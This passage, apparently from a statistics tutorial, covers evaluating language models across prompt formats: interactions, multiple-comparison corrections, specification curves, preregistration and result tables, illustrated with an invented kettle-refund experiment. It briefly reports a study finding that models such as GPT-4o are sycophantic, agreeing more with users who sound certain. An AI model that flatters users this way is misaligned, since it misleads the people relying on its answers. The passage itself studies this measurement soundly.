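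With 350 replies, the evaluator would detect the 15-point interaction about 29% of the time and the 7.5-point one about 11% of the time. A significant result would also be misleading, because the standard error is 10.7 points and only estimates of at least 21 points in either direction would be significant. If the true interaction is 7.5 points, every significant estimate will be at least 2.8 times the true size or have the wrong sign.

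The grid planned earlier for the kettle experiment had 200 replies per cell. Comparing two formats at two prices, with the thinking setting fixed, uses four cells, or 800 replies. If those replies were independent, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 20 points. Because the complaints are repeated, the evaluator should check this figure by simulating data from the mixed model, using the variation estimated in the pilot.

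### How the scale can create an interaction

Suppose a higher price raises the refund rate from 10% to 20% under one format and from 50% to 69.2% under another. The effect is larger under the second format in percentage points (19.2 versus 10), but the higher price multiplies the odds of a refund by 2.25 under both. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4 under the first format and from 1:1 to 2.25:1 under the second.

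A linear regression on these rates would show an interaction of 9.2 points, while a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, would show none. Effects that are equal in points can also be unequal in odds. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, but going from 50% to 60% multiplies them by 1.5.

Either model can be appropriate, depending on the question. A shop that wants to know how many extra refunds it will pay for needs percentage points. Odds ratios may be more useful to a researcher who thinks that price shifts the language model's underlying preference by a constant amount, which changes the refund rate less when the preference is already strong. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, because formats often change the overall refund rate, and one of the two scales may then show an interaction simply because the rates differ. If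 price raises refunds under one format and lowers them under another, there is an interaction whichever scale the evaluator uses, because the two effects have opposite signs on both.

Simons used a linear model because readers can read its coefficients as percentage points. His model can't predict percentages below 0 or above 100, as some linear models do, because it has enough coefficients to reproduce the average of each of the six cells exactly. It can also estimate a change from zero, for which an ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate. For example, one of his 21 ideas, that the footnote points students towards introductory reading, appeared eight times with the badly fitting examples, which mention that use of citations, and never without them.

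A floor creates the same problem less obviously. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten versions that weren't questions. These varied in how certain the user sounded ("I believe", "I am convinced"), whether the text said "I" or "the user", and whether the claim was affirmed or denied. Two other language models scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

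Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Sycophancy also increased with the user's certainty and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The institute's published summary gives the effect of each factor separately and doesn't report interactions between them.

The summary reports that GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the other two models. Because sycophancy was near zero on questions for every model, a model that is less sycophantic overall must show a smaller gap in points between questions and non-questions. An evaluator could describe this as an interaction between model and framing, or as the same proportional effect on a smaller total. The design also limits which interactions can be tested. Three levels of certainty, two perspectives and two directions would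 make twelve versions, but there were only ten, presumably because a plain statement such as "Running is good for you" names no believer. If so, the effect of perspective on plain statements is undefined.

### When to average over formats and when to compare them

Researchers treat a factor as fixed when they want to know about its particular settings, and as random when those settings are only a sample from a larger set. Paraphrases of a request for a reason are usually random, since another evaluator could have written different ones and would expect the same conclusion. Reason-first, answer-first and delayed formats should be treated as fixed, because there are only a few of them, they differ in ways that matter, and an average across them may not match any way the model is actually used.

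Paraphrased prompts aren't necessarily interchangeable, however. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, rewrote the instructions given to language models that grade other models' answers. Human annotators rated how closely the versions matched in the task they asked for, giving an average of 76 out of 100. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' grades scored 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt, but five paraphrases averaged only 0.40 across the main groups of tasks.

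Rewording the prompt sometimes changed which model ranked best, so the prompt interacted with the model under test. When the judges graded factual answers to one set of questions, 43.3% of the rank positions changed between prompts, while none changed for one set of everyday dialogues. Random wordings can therefore still have large effects, and the evaluator needs to estimate how much the results vary between wordings as well as average over them. Ranks exaggerate small changes when two models are nearly tied, so the evaluator should measure this variation in scores too.

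In PILAPS, Cao and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompting method. They found no overall effect of version (p = 0.81), so in their main analysis they let each version shift accuracy by a constant amount. But the third version was the worst for step-by-step reasoning (64.84%) and the best for mental-state reasoning (68.45%), and these differences partly cancel in the overall test. It makes little sense to average the two third versions, because they share a number but have different reasoning instructions.

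The versions also differed in content. The third version for step-by-step reasoning told the model to consider each answer option in turn. The third version for mental states asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning", which is a useful hint in a test of non-literal language. An evaluator who suspects that such a phrase matters should treat it as a fixed factor and vary it alone.

Cao and colleagues also tested the versions within each method. They found an effect under step-by-step reasoning (p < 0.001) and mental-state reasoning (p = 0.006) but not under direct answering (p = 0.77), and concluded that the reasoning prompts were more sensitive to wording. The ranges are consistent with this, at about 1.5 and 1.6 points for the reasoning prompts and 0.3 for direct answering. But the separate p-values alone can't show that sensitivity differed between methods, just as they couldn't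 show a difference between slopes.

Even a distinct prompting method is sometimes a nuisance variable for the question being studied. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models understand regional Chinese expressions in *RegioZH*. For the five models that also received other prompts, average accuracy under the standard prompt was about 69% for Taiwan and 37% for Singapore. Assigning the model an expert role raised accuracy by an average of 2.80 points for Taiwan and 3.84 for Singapore. This narrowed the 32-point gap by only about one point, so a researcher testing whether the gap exists would find it with either prompt.

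A researcher choosing a prompt for one model would need that model's separate results. The expert role helped in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region. A structured reasoning prompt helped in only 14, about what would be expected by chance. But it improved GPT-5.1's accuracy in every region and sharply lowered that of a smaller model, Ministral-3-14B, in two.

### More draws or more wordings

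Drawing a hundred replies from one prompt gives a precise estimate for that prompt. It says nothing about how the result would change with another. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured both kinds of variation. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 draws per combination. For model $m$, prompt $p$ and run $r$, they described the score as

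$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far a model departs from that average, $\beta_p$ is how far a prompt departs from it, $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the extra effect of pairing a particular model with a particular prompt, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the variation between repeated runs. An automated scorer rated originality, and the researchers counted the ideas in each reply. The last row of the second column is what remains after subtracting the three shares they report.

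| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Repeated runs of the same pairing | 10.56% | 33.70% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |

The prompt had little average effect on the number of ideas, but the pairing of model and prompt accounted for more than twice as much variation as the prompt alone. An evaluator who looked only at the average effect of each prompt would have missed this.

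These shares also show how to spend a budget. If one model answers $J$ prompts with $R$ draws each, the variance of its average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pairing}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{JR}.$$

For originality, with the total variance set to 100, an estimate of a model's average from one prompt with 100 draws has an error variance of 48.6. Using ten prompts with ten draws each reduces this to 5.0 for the same number of replies. Ten prompts with a single draw each give 5.9, so those ten replies would be far more informative about the model in general than the hundred from one prompt. The same applies to the kettle experiment, where the relevant variation is how much the effect of price differs between wordings. Repeated draws are still needed to distinguish the effect of changing a prompt from chance, but after a few of them, new wordings are more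 useful than more draws.

Haase and colleagues warn against the "fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers treat a sample of prompts or draws as though it were the whole population. A version of this objection applies to their own figure for prompts. They give a 95% interval of 35.82% to 37.14%, but they calculated it by resampling runs within the same ten prompts. If those prompts were a random sample from a larger set, the variance between prompts in that set could plausibly be anywhere from about half the estimate to over three times it.

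The prompts also weren't a random sample. Some made minor changes, such as a paraphrase or added typing errors, while others told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid obvious ideas. A set of only paraphrases would probably have given a much smaller share. The study also used only one object, so it can't show whether the same prompts would help with a brick or a paperclip.

### Which tests to run, and how to correct for them

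An evaluator with one planned question, such as whether price matters more under reason-first than answer-first, should test that single interaction and report the result whatever it is. With four formats and no particular prediction, the regression has three product terms. The evaluator should first test all three jointly to see whether the price effect differs between any of the formats, and then compare pairs of formats.

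A joint test for interaction should include only the product terms. Simons tested for any difference among his six settings. This involves five coefficients, but only two are product terms, so a significant result could come entirely from the average effect of the four steps or of the examples.

When several tests remain, the evaluator needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests limits the chance of even one false positive. Holm's method limits that chance equally well and misses fewer real effects. To apply it, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each in turn with 5% divided by the number of tests still left. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

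Suppose four interaction tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The two smallest p-values pass, but 0.03 fails, so the method stops there. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the three smallest pass. Holm's method suits a few tests that each support a separate claim, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for patterns to follow up.

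Simons tested whether the hypotheses reused 78 words and word stems from his examples, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. The effects for seven stems from the fitting examples remained significant after correction, including "genealog", whose share of hypotheses rose by 13.3 percentage points. None of the effects for stems specific to the badly fitting examples did, although "social" and "reader" each rose by 6.7 points. He also reports three average effects for each of the 21 ideas, but without a correction. If none of those 63 effects were real, about three would pass the 5% threshold by chance, so the weakest of the dozen effects he highlights deserve some caution.

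Partial pooling offers another way to handle many estimates. It pulls each one towards the average, and it pulls harder when the estimate is imprecise. If $d_j$ is the estimated price effect under wording $j$, $s_j$ its standard error, $\bar d$ the average effect and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true effects across wordings, the adjusted estimate is

$$\bar d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}\,(d_j - \bar d).$$

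Suppose the average price effect is 15 points and the true effects typically differ from it by 5 points. One wording shows an effect of 40 points with a standard error of 10. The fraction is $25/125 = 0.2$, so the adjusted estimate is 20 points. With four times as many replies, the standard error would be 5, and an observed effect of 40 points would shrink only to 27.5. Adjusting the estimates this way makes it much harder for an evaluator to pick out a wording whose large effect was mostly luck.

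The mixed model makes this adjustment automatically for its random terms. The adjustment works best when there are many wordings and the evaluator has no reason to rank them in advance. Two or three formats are too few to estimate $\tau$ reliably, and pulling a reason-first result towards an answer-first one may hide the difference under study.

### A format effect that other features may explain

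Correcting for many tests doesn't help if two features of the prompts vary together. Subasic and colleagues looked for a feature of wording that made different models agree more when grading the same answers. They used GPT-5 to code 50 judge prompts on features such as the role given to the judge, the length of the instructions and how strictly the prompt required a particular output format. In the one test of seven that stood out, each step up a four-level scale of strictness, from loose phrasing to "strictly following", went with a rise of 0.076 in agreement between models (p = 0.0007 after Holm's correction).

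Holding the other coded features fixed reduced the slope to 0.031 (p = 0.17). The prompts were not designed to vary strictness alone, so the stricter ones also differed in other ways. The small p-value for the original slope showed that the pattern was unlikely to come from chance, but not that strictness had caused it.

The adjusted result doesn't rule out an effect of strictness, and the loss of significance isn't itself evidence that the slope changed. Treating the p-value as if it came from an ordinary test gives a standard error of about 0.023 and an interval from slightly below zero to about 0.075, just under the original estimate. More direct evidence comes from one family of prompts that the researchers had written to span the levels of strictness, where the slope was 0.005.

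## Deciding what to claim and how to report it

After estimating the effect under each format and testing whether the estimates differ, the evaluator still has to decide which claim to make. "A higher price makes refunds more likely" could mean that this happens under one format, on average across the formats people use, or under every format tested. The same data can support one of these claims and contradict another.

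### Matching the claim to an estimand

Suppose a higher price raises the refund rate by 10 points in format A and lowers it by 5 points in format B. Let $\Delta_f$ be the effect in format $f$, and $w_f$ the share of real uses in that format.

| Claim | Estimand | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Price has this effect under format A | $\Delta_A$ | +10 points |
| Price has this effect on average, with equal weights | $\tfrac12\Delta_A + \tfrac12\Delta_B$ | +2.5 points |
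| Price has this effect in use, where nine uses in ten are of format B | $0.1\,\Delta_A + 0.9\,\Delta_B$ | −3.5 points |
| Price never lowers refunds by more than this | $\min_f \Delta_f$ | −5 points |
| Price raises refunds in every format tested | $\Delta_f > 0$ for all $f$ | False |

The two averages have opposite signs although the model's behaviour is the same in both. A shop that wants to forecast its total refunds needs the average weighted by use.

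A report of the worst case should say which direction counts as worse. A shop worried about costs will care most about the +10, while a customer with an expensive broken kettle will care about the −5. The most extreme of several estimates also tends to be more extreme than the true effect. If five formats all have a true effect of 5 points and each estimate has a standard error of 3, the lowest estimate will be about 1.5 points on average. The evaluator should therefore test the worst format again on new complaints before reporting the result.

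To claim that an effect holds in every format, the evaluator needs a significant result in the same direction in each one. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any one test fails. But this standard is hard to meet even when the effect is real in every format. If five independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, all five will detect it only 33% of the time. A failure in one format may just mean that the evaluator collected too few replies in that format.

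Evaluators often don't know the weights. Equal weights are then a guess like any other, and it is more useful to report the weight at which the conclusion changes. If format A has a share $w$ of the uses, the average effect is

$$10w - 5(1 - w) = 15w - 5,$$

which is positive only when format A accounts for more than a third of them. Even rough knowledge helps. If the shop's logs suggest that $w$ lies between 20% and 50%, the average lies between −2 and +2.5 points, so the evaluator shouldn't claim a direction.

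Weighting by use also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states this assumption formally, as

$$Q(dz, dy, ds) = Q_Z(dz)\,P(dy, ds \mid z).$$

Here $z$ describes the kind of case, $y$ is the outcome and $s$ is any extra signal about it. The mix of cases changes from the one in the test to the one in use, $Q_Z$, but the behaviour within each kind of case, $P$, stays the same. If customers who ask for reasons also send harder complaints, format alone doesn't describe the case in enough detail, and the evaluator needs weights for combinations of format and difficulty.

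The weights can also depend on the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two models help users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. For difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are more often excellent, so its users are more likely to try something harder next. On the second request, the old model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and the new model receives 10 and 80. The old model succeeds 83.3% of the time and the new one only 72.2%, although the new model is at least as good at both kinds. With the old model's mix of requests, the new model would have scored 87.8%.

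Li shows that benchmarks estimate how models compare on the same prompts, while live trials estimate how they compare on the prompts each model attracts. More data won't make the two comparisons converge. They are guaranteed to rank the models alike only if the difference on shared prompts is large relative to the change in the mix of prompts and to how unevenly the new model performs across them. This is a good reason to publish the kettle experiment's result for each format, so that others can reweight the results when customers' habits change.

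### How a format can undermine a claim

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) combines two traditions in psychology into a "dual-validity framework" for research on language models. Psychological testing addresses what a score means, and experimental design addresses whether a study justifies a causal conclusion. Lin argues that studies of a model's own behaviour need both, because the same reply is a measurement and the outcome of an experiment. A format can undermine any of the four kinds of validity below.

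Construct validity is whether a score measures what its name suggests. Lin describes a study in which GPT-4 gave no definite answer when researchers asked whether a character in a story knew something, but answered correctly when they asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. An evaluator who asked only the first question would have measured how readily the model commits to an answer and reported it as poor understanding of other minds. A position lock is a more extreme failure of the same kind.

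Internal validity concerns whether the factor the evaluator varied caused the difference. Lin criticises a cultural psychology study that prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English, because any difference between the groups might come from the language of the prompt. In another experiment, when researchers raised a product's price from 5 to 8 dollars, the model inferred that competitors' prices had changed too, and its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. A model might likewise assume that a more expensive kettle has a longer guarantee. Stating the guarantee in every complaint would prevent this, but it could make the guarantee seem unusually important.

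External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. Lin says that researchers must often limit a causal claim to the exact wording they tested. Benchmark scores, for example, can depend heavily on the prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Qwen3's published score on one task, which came from a single default prompt, was near the top of the range that other prompts produced. The published scores for the BGE family of models on three tasks were near the bottom. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined scores for how well a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and found that the ranking of models also changed with the prompt. Averaging over many prompts can correct this, but adding more test items under one prompt can't.

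Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the analysis supports the inference. Lin's examples include a researcher who treats 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants. An evaluator makes a similar mistake by testing only one reason-first prompt and reporting a narrow interval for reason-first prompts in general.

Lin notes that averaging over formats reduces bias only to the extent that the formats' effects are symmetrical. Swapping the labels A and B meets this condition fairly well when the model has a mild bias towards one letter. But if one layout inflates the refund rate by 6 points and another inflates it by 2, their average is still 4 points too high.

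### Specification curves

Even within one format, the evaluator must choose a wording, a temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and a rule for refusals. A specification is one complete set of such choices. In specification-curve analysis, the researcher lists the defensible specifications, estimates the effect under each and reports all the estimates. The graph usually has two panels, as in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). The upper panel shows the estimates in order of size with their confidence intervals. The lower panel marks the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see whether all the negative estimates share one choice.

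*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plots 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and support for welfare. Whether a result was positive or negative depended on combinations of analysis choices, and no single choice separated the two groups.

That curve reanalyses existing survey data, but when the choices concern the prompt, each specification needs new replies from the model. Crainic, Yee and Koh built such a curve in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* for language models that play survey respondents. Their grid had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. The specifications varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of worked examples.

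The simulated respondents differed by party on all three questions (p < 0.0001), and the difference was in a consistent direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications. The effects of the six choices varied by topic. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16.0% of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5%, the next largest share. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. If the design was balanced, the separate effects of the six choices add up to less than half the variance on gun control, because none of the other four exceeded 6.5%. The rest would come from combinations of choices, differences between the simulated respondents, and chance.

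These results support a claim about direction much better than one about size. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap in the real survey. A specification curve alone could not have revealed this exaggeration, because it compares the estimates with one another and not with the real survey.

The full width of a curve can also mislead. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested for anchoring, in which an initial number pulls a model's later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects well above the usual human range, and Vaccaro concludes that a researcher could report almost any answer by choosing among them. This is a fair warning about selective reporting, but the specifications covered five different questions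 and three distances between the anchor and the answer, and real anchoring may well vary with both. Each set of replies was also analysed twice, with and without excluding outliers, so there were only 1,215 separate sets. Even if the true effect were the same in all of them, chance would typically put the highest and lowest estimates about 3.3 standard errors from it.

### When wording matters less than other choices

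In a study of simulated participants, rewording the prompt had a smaller effect than changing the description of the participant. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had ten models take part in reconstructions of 12 psychology and economics experiments. They compared four "agent designs", which gave the model no description of a participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, the same instruction with details such as age and gender, or those details with a life story. Their score is the estimated probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion about an effect.

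For two models and two of the experiments, they also tried three wordings of the design with demographic details. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points.

| Model and experiment | Across three wordings | Across four agent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, views on campus drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
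| DeepSeek V3.2, views on campus drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

The designs made more difference in all four rows, but the comparison slightly favours that result because the range of four random numbers is on average about 22% wider than the range of three. The difference in the top row is only 33%. A shift of 13.3 points from rewording alone is also large. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), which tested 18 models on predicting Americans' policy opinions, reports severe sensitivity to wording.

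The gun-control result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result because their paraphrases kept the information in the prompt the same, whereas reframing a question about guns may change what the question is about. An evaluator should therefore say whether a "prompt variant" is a paraphrase or a change of content before comparing its effect with anything else.

The same study shows how a conclusion can depend on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. Adding demographic details raised the score by 3.4 points on average. This gain was significant in a test across the ten models (p = 0.010), but when Liu and colleagues resampled the 12 experiments instead, the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 7.6 points. There is fairly good evidence that the details help models on these 12 experiments, but weaker evidence that they would help on others. Adding a life story changed the average by only −0.7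 points, but scores rose by more than 2 points for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and fell by more than 2 for 11.

### Does a curve over arbitrary prompts answer anyone's question?

A critic could object that no user draws a prompt at random from a researcher's list. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) makes the related point that studies comparing prompts can identify only the best of a limited set, which the researcher chose by intuition. There also isn't always a single best option. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of simulating 85 survey respondents, and those that did well on one criterion, such as ranking the respondents correctly, often did badly on another.

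The objection is correct about summaries of the whole curve, because they weight each format by the number of wordings the evaluator happens to write for it. If the effect is again +10 points in format A and −5 in format B, and wording makes no difference within a format, then with eight wordings of A and two of B, 80% of the specifications show a positive effect and the average is +7 points. With two wordings of A and eight of B, 20% are positive and the average is −2.

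In reply to a similar objection, Vaccaro argues that a single specification is also arbitrary, and that researchers can commit in advance to a set of specifications and a rule for combining them. This prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't ensure that the set is relevant to the claim. To make it relevant, the evaluator should vary only the choices that the claim leaves open. If the claim is about reason-first prompts in general, the curve should include many reason-first wordings and no answer-first ones. The evaluator can then draw a separate curve for each format and, if combining them, weight each format by how much it is used. A curve built this way helps readers judge whether the result would hold under another reasonable wording.

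### What to fix before running

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI systems. Adapted to a comparison of formats, the plan should contain:

- the claim in one sentence, with its estimand and weights
- the exact model version, access method, system prompt, temperature, thinking setting and length limit
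- the full text of every prompt, including all the variants for any robustness check
- the number of complaints and replies per cell, and the number of events below which you won't interpret a cell
- the rules for extracting answers, repeating failed requests and handling refusals
- the main test, its scale and any correction for multiple tests
- the number of prompts and models you tried in the pilot, and what you learned from them

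The plan can include decisions that depend on the pilot if it states the rule for making them. For example, the evaluator might commit to writing less clear-cut complaints if the model grants refunds for more than 90% of the complaints in the pilot. Findings outside the plan are still worth reporting as exploratory. Mao's finding that explanations were longer under the forced format is one example, and a new experiment could test it as a prediction.

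Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs one dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro rightly answers that low costs make it easier to try many versions and report one. Low costs also let a researcher run the whole study before registering it. The template asks researchers to declare that they haven't done this, but readers can't check. A better safeguard, affordable because model replies are cheap, is to confirm the main result on complaints that somebody else writes after the registration date.

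### A model results table

The table below shows results from an invented version of the kettle experiment. In format A, the model gives its reason before its answer, and in format B, it gives its answer first. The evaluator requested 400 replies for each cell.

| | Refunds, cheap kettle | Refunds, expensive kettle | Effect of price (95% interval) | Replies excluded, cheap and expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
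| Reason-first | 152 of 380 (40%) | 190 of 380 (50%) | +10.0 points (3.0 to 17.0) | 20 and 20, all unfinished |
| Answer-first | 180 of 400 (45%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | −5.0 points (−11.8 to 1.8) | 0 and 0 |
| Interaction (reason-first minus answer-first) | | | +15.0 points (5.2 to 24.8) | |
| Pooled by use (10% reason-first, 90% answer-first) | | | −3.5 points (−9.7 to 2.7) | |
| Pooled with equal weights | | | +2.5 points (−2.4 to 7.4) | |

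These intervals treat the replies as independent. In a real study, they should come from the mixed model.

The evaluator can claim that a higher price made refunds more likely under reason-first, and that its effect differed between the formats. Counting the unfinished replies in the least favourable way still leaves an effect of +4.5 points in this sample, so they don't overturn the first claim. The table doesn't support a claim that a higher price makes refunds less likely in use, because the interval for that effect includes zero. The evaluator should collect more answer-first replies to settle this, since they carry 90% of the weight.

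The exclusions column is worth including even when every entry is zero. *Validating LLMs in social science* found that researchers often fail to report how they extracted answers from replies. By contrast, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists the rates of missing, unreadable and cut-off replies for each model and way of asking. For Qwen3 8B, the log shows no missing or cut-off replies in two of the conditions, although the average reply was 178 tokens in one and 56 in the other. Readers can therefore rule out missing or cut-off replies as the cause of any difference between those two conditions.

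### Questions for a reviewer

The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. What is the claim, and which formats and weights does it cover? If the paper names no format, assume that the claim covers only the prompts the researchers used.
2. Are there separate results for every format? If not, ask for them before considering any average.
3. How many events and exclusions does each cell have? Disregard any cell with no events.
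4. Could the format have produced the answers? Look for checks on the labels and the parser.
5. If the paper claims that formats differ, does it test the interaction?
6. What did the researchers fix in advance, and how many prompts, models and analyses did they try? If they can't say, treat the result as exploratory.
7. Does the pooled estimate use weights that match the claim, and would other plausible weights change its sign?
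8. Do the title and abstract keep to the formats tested? If the result comes from one wording, they should say so.
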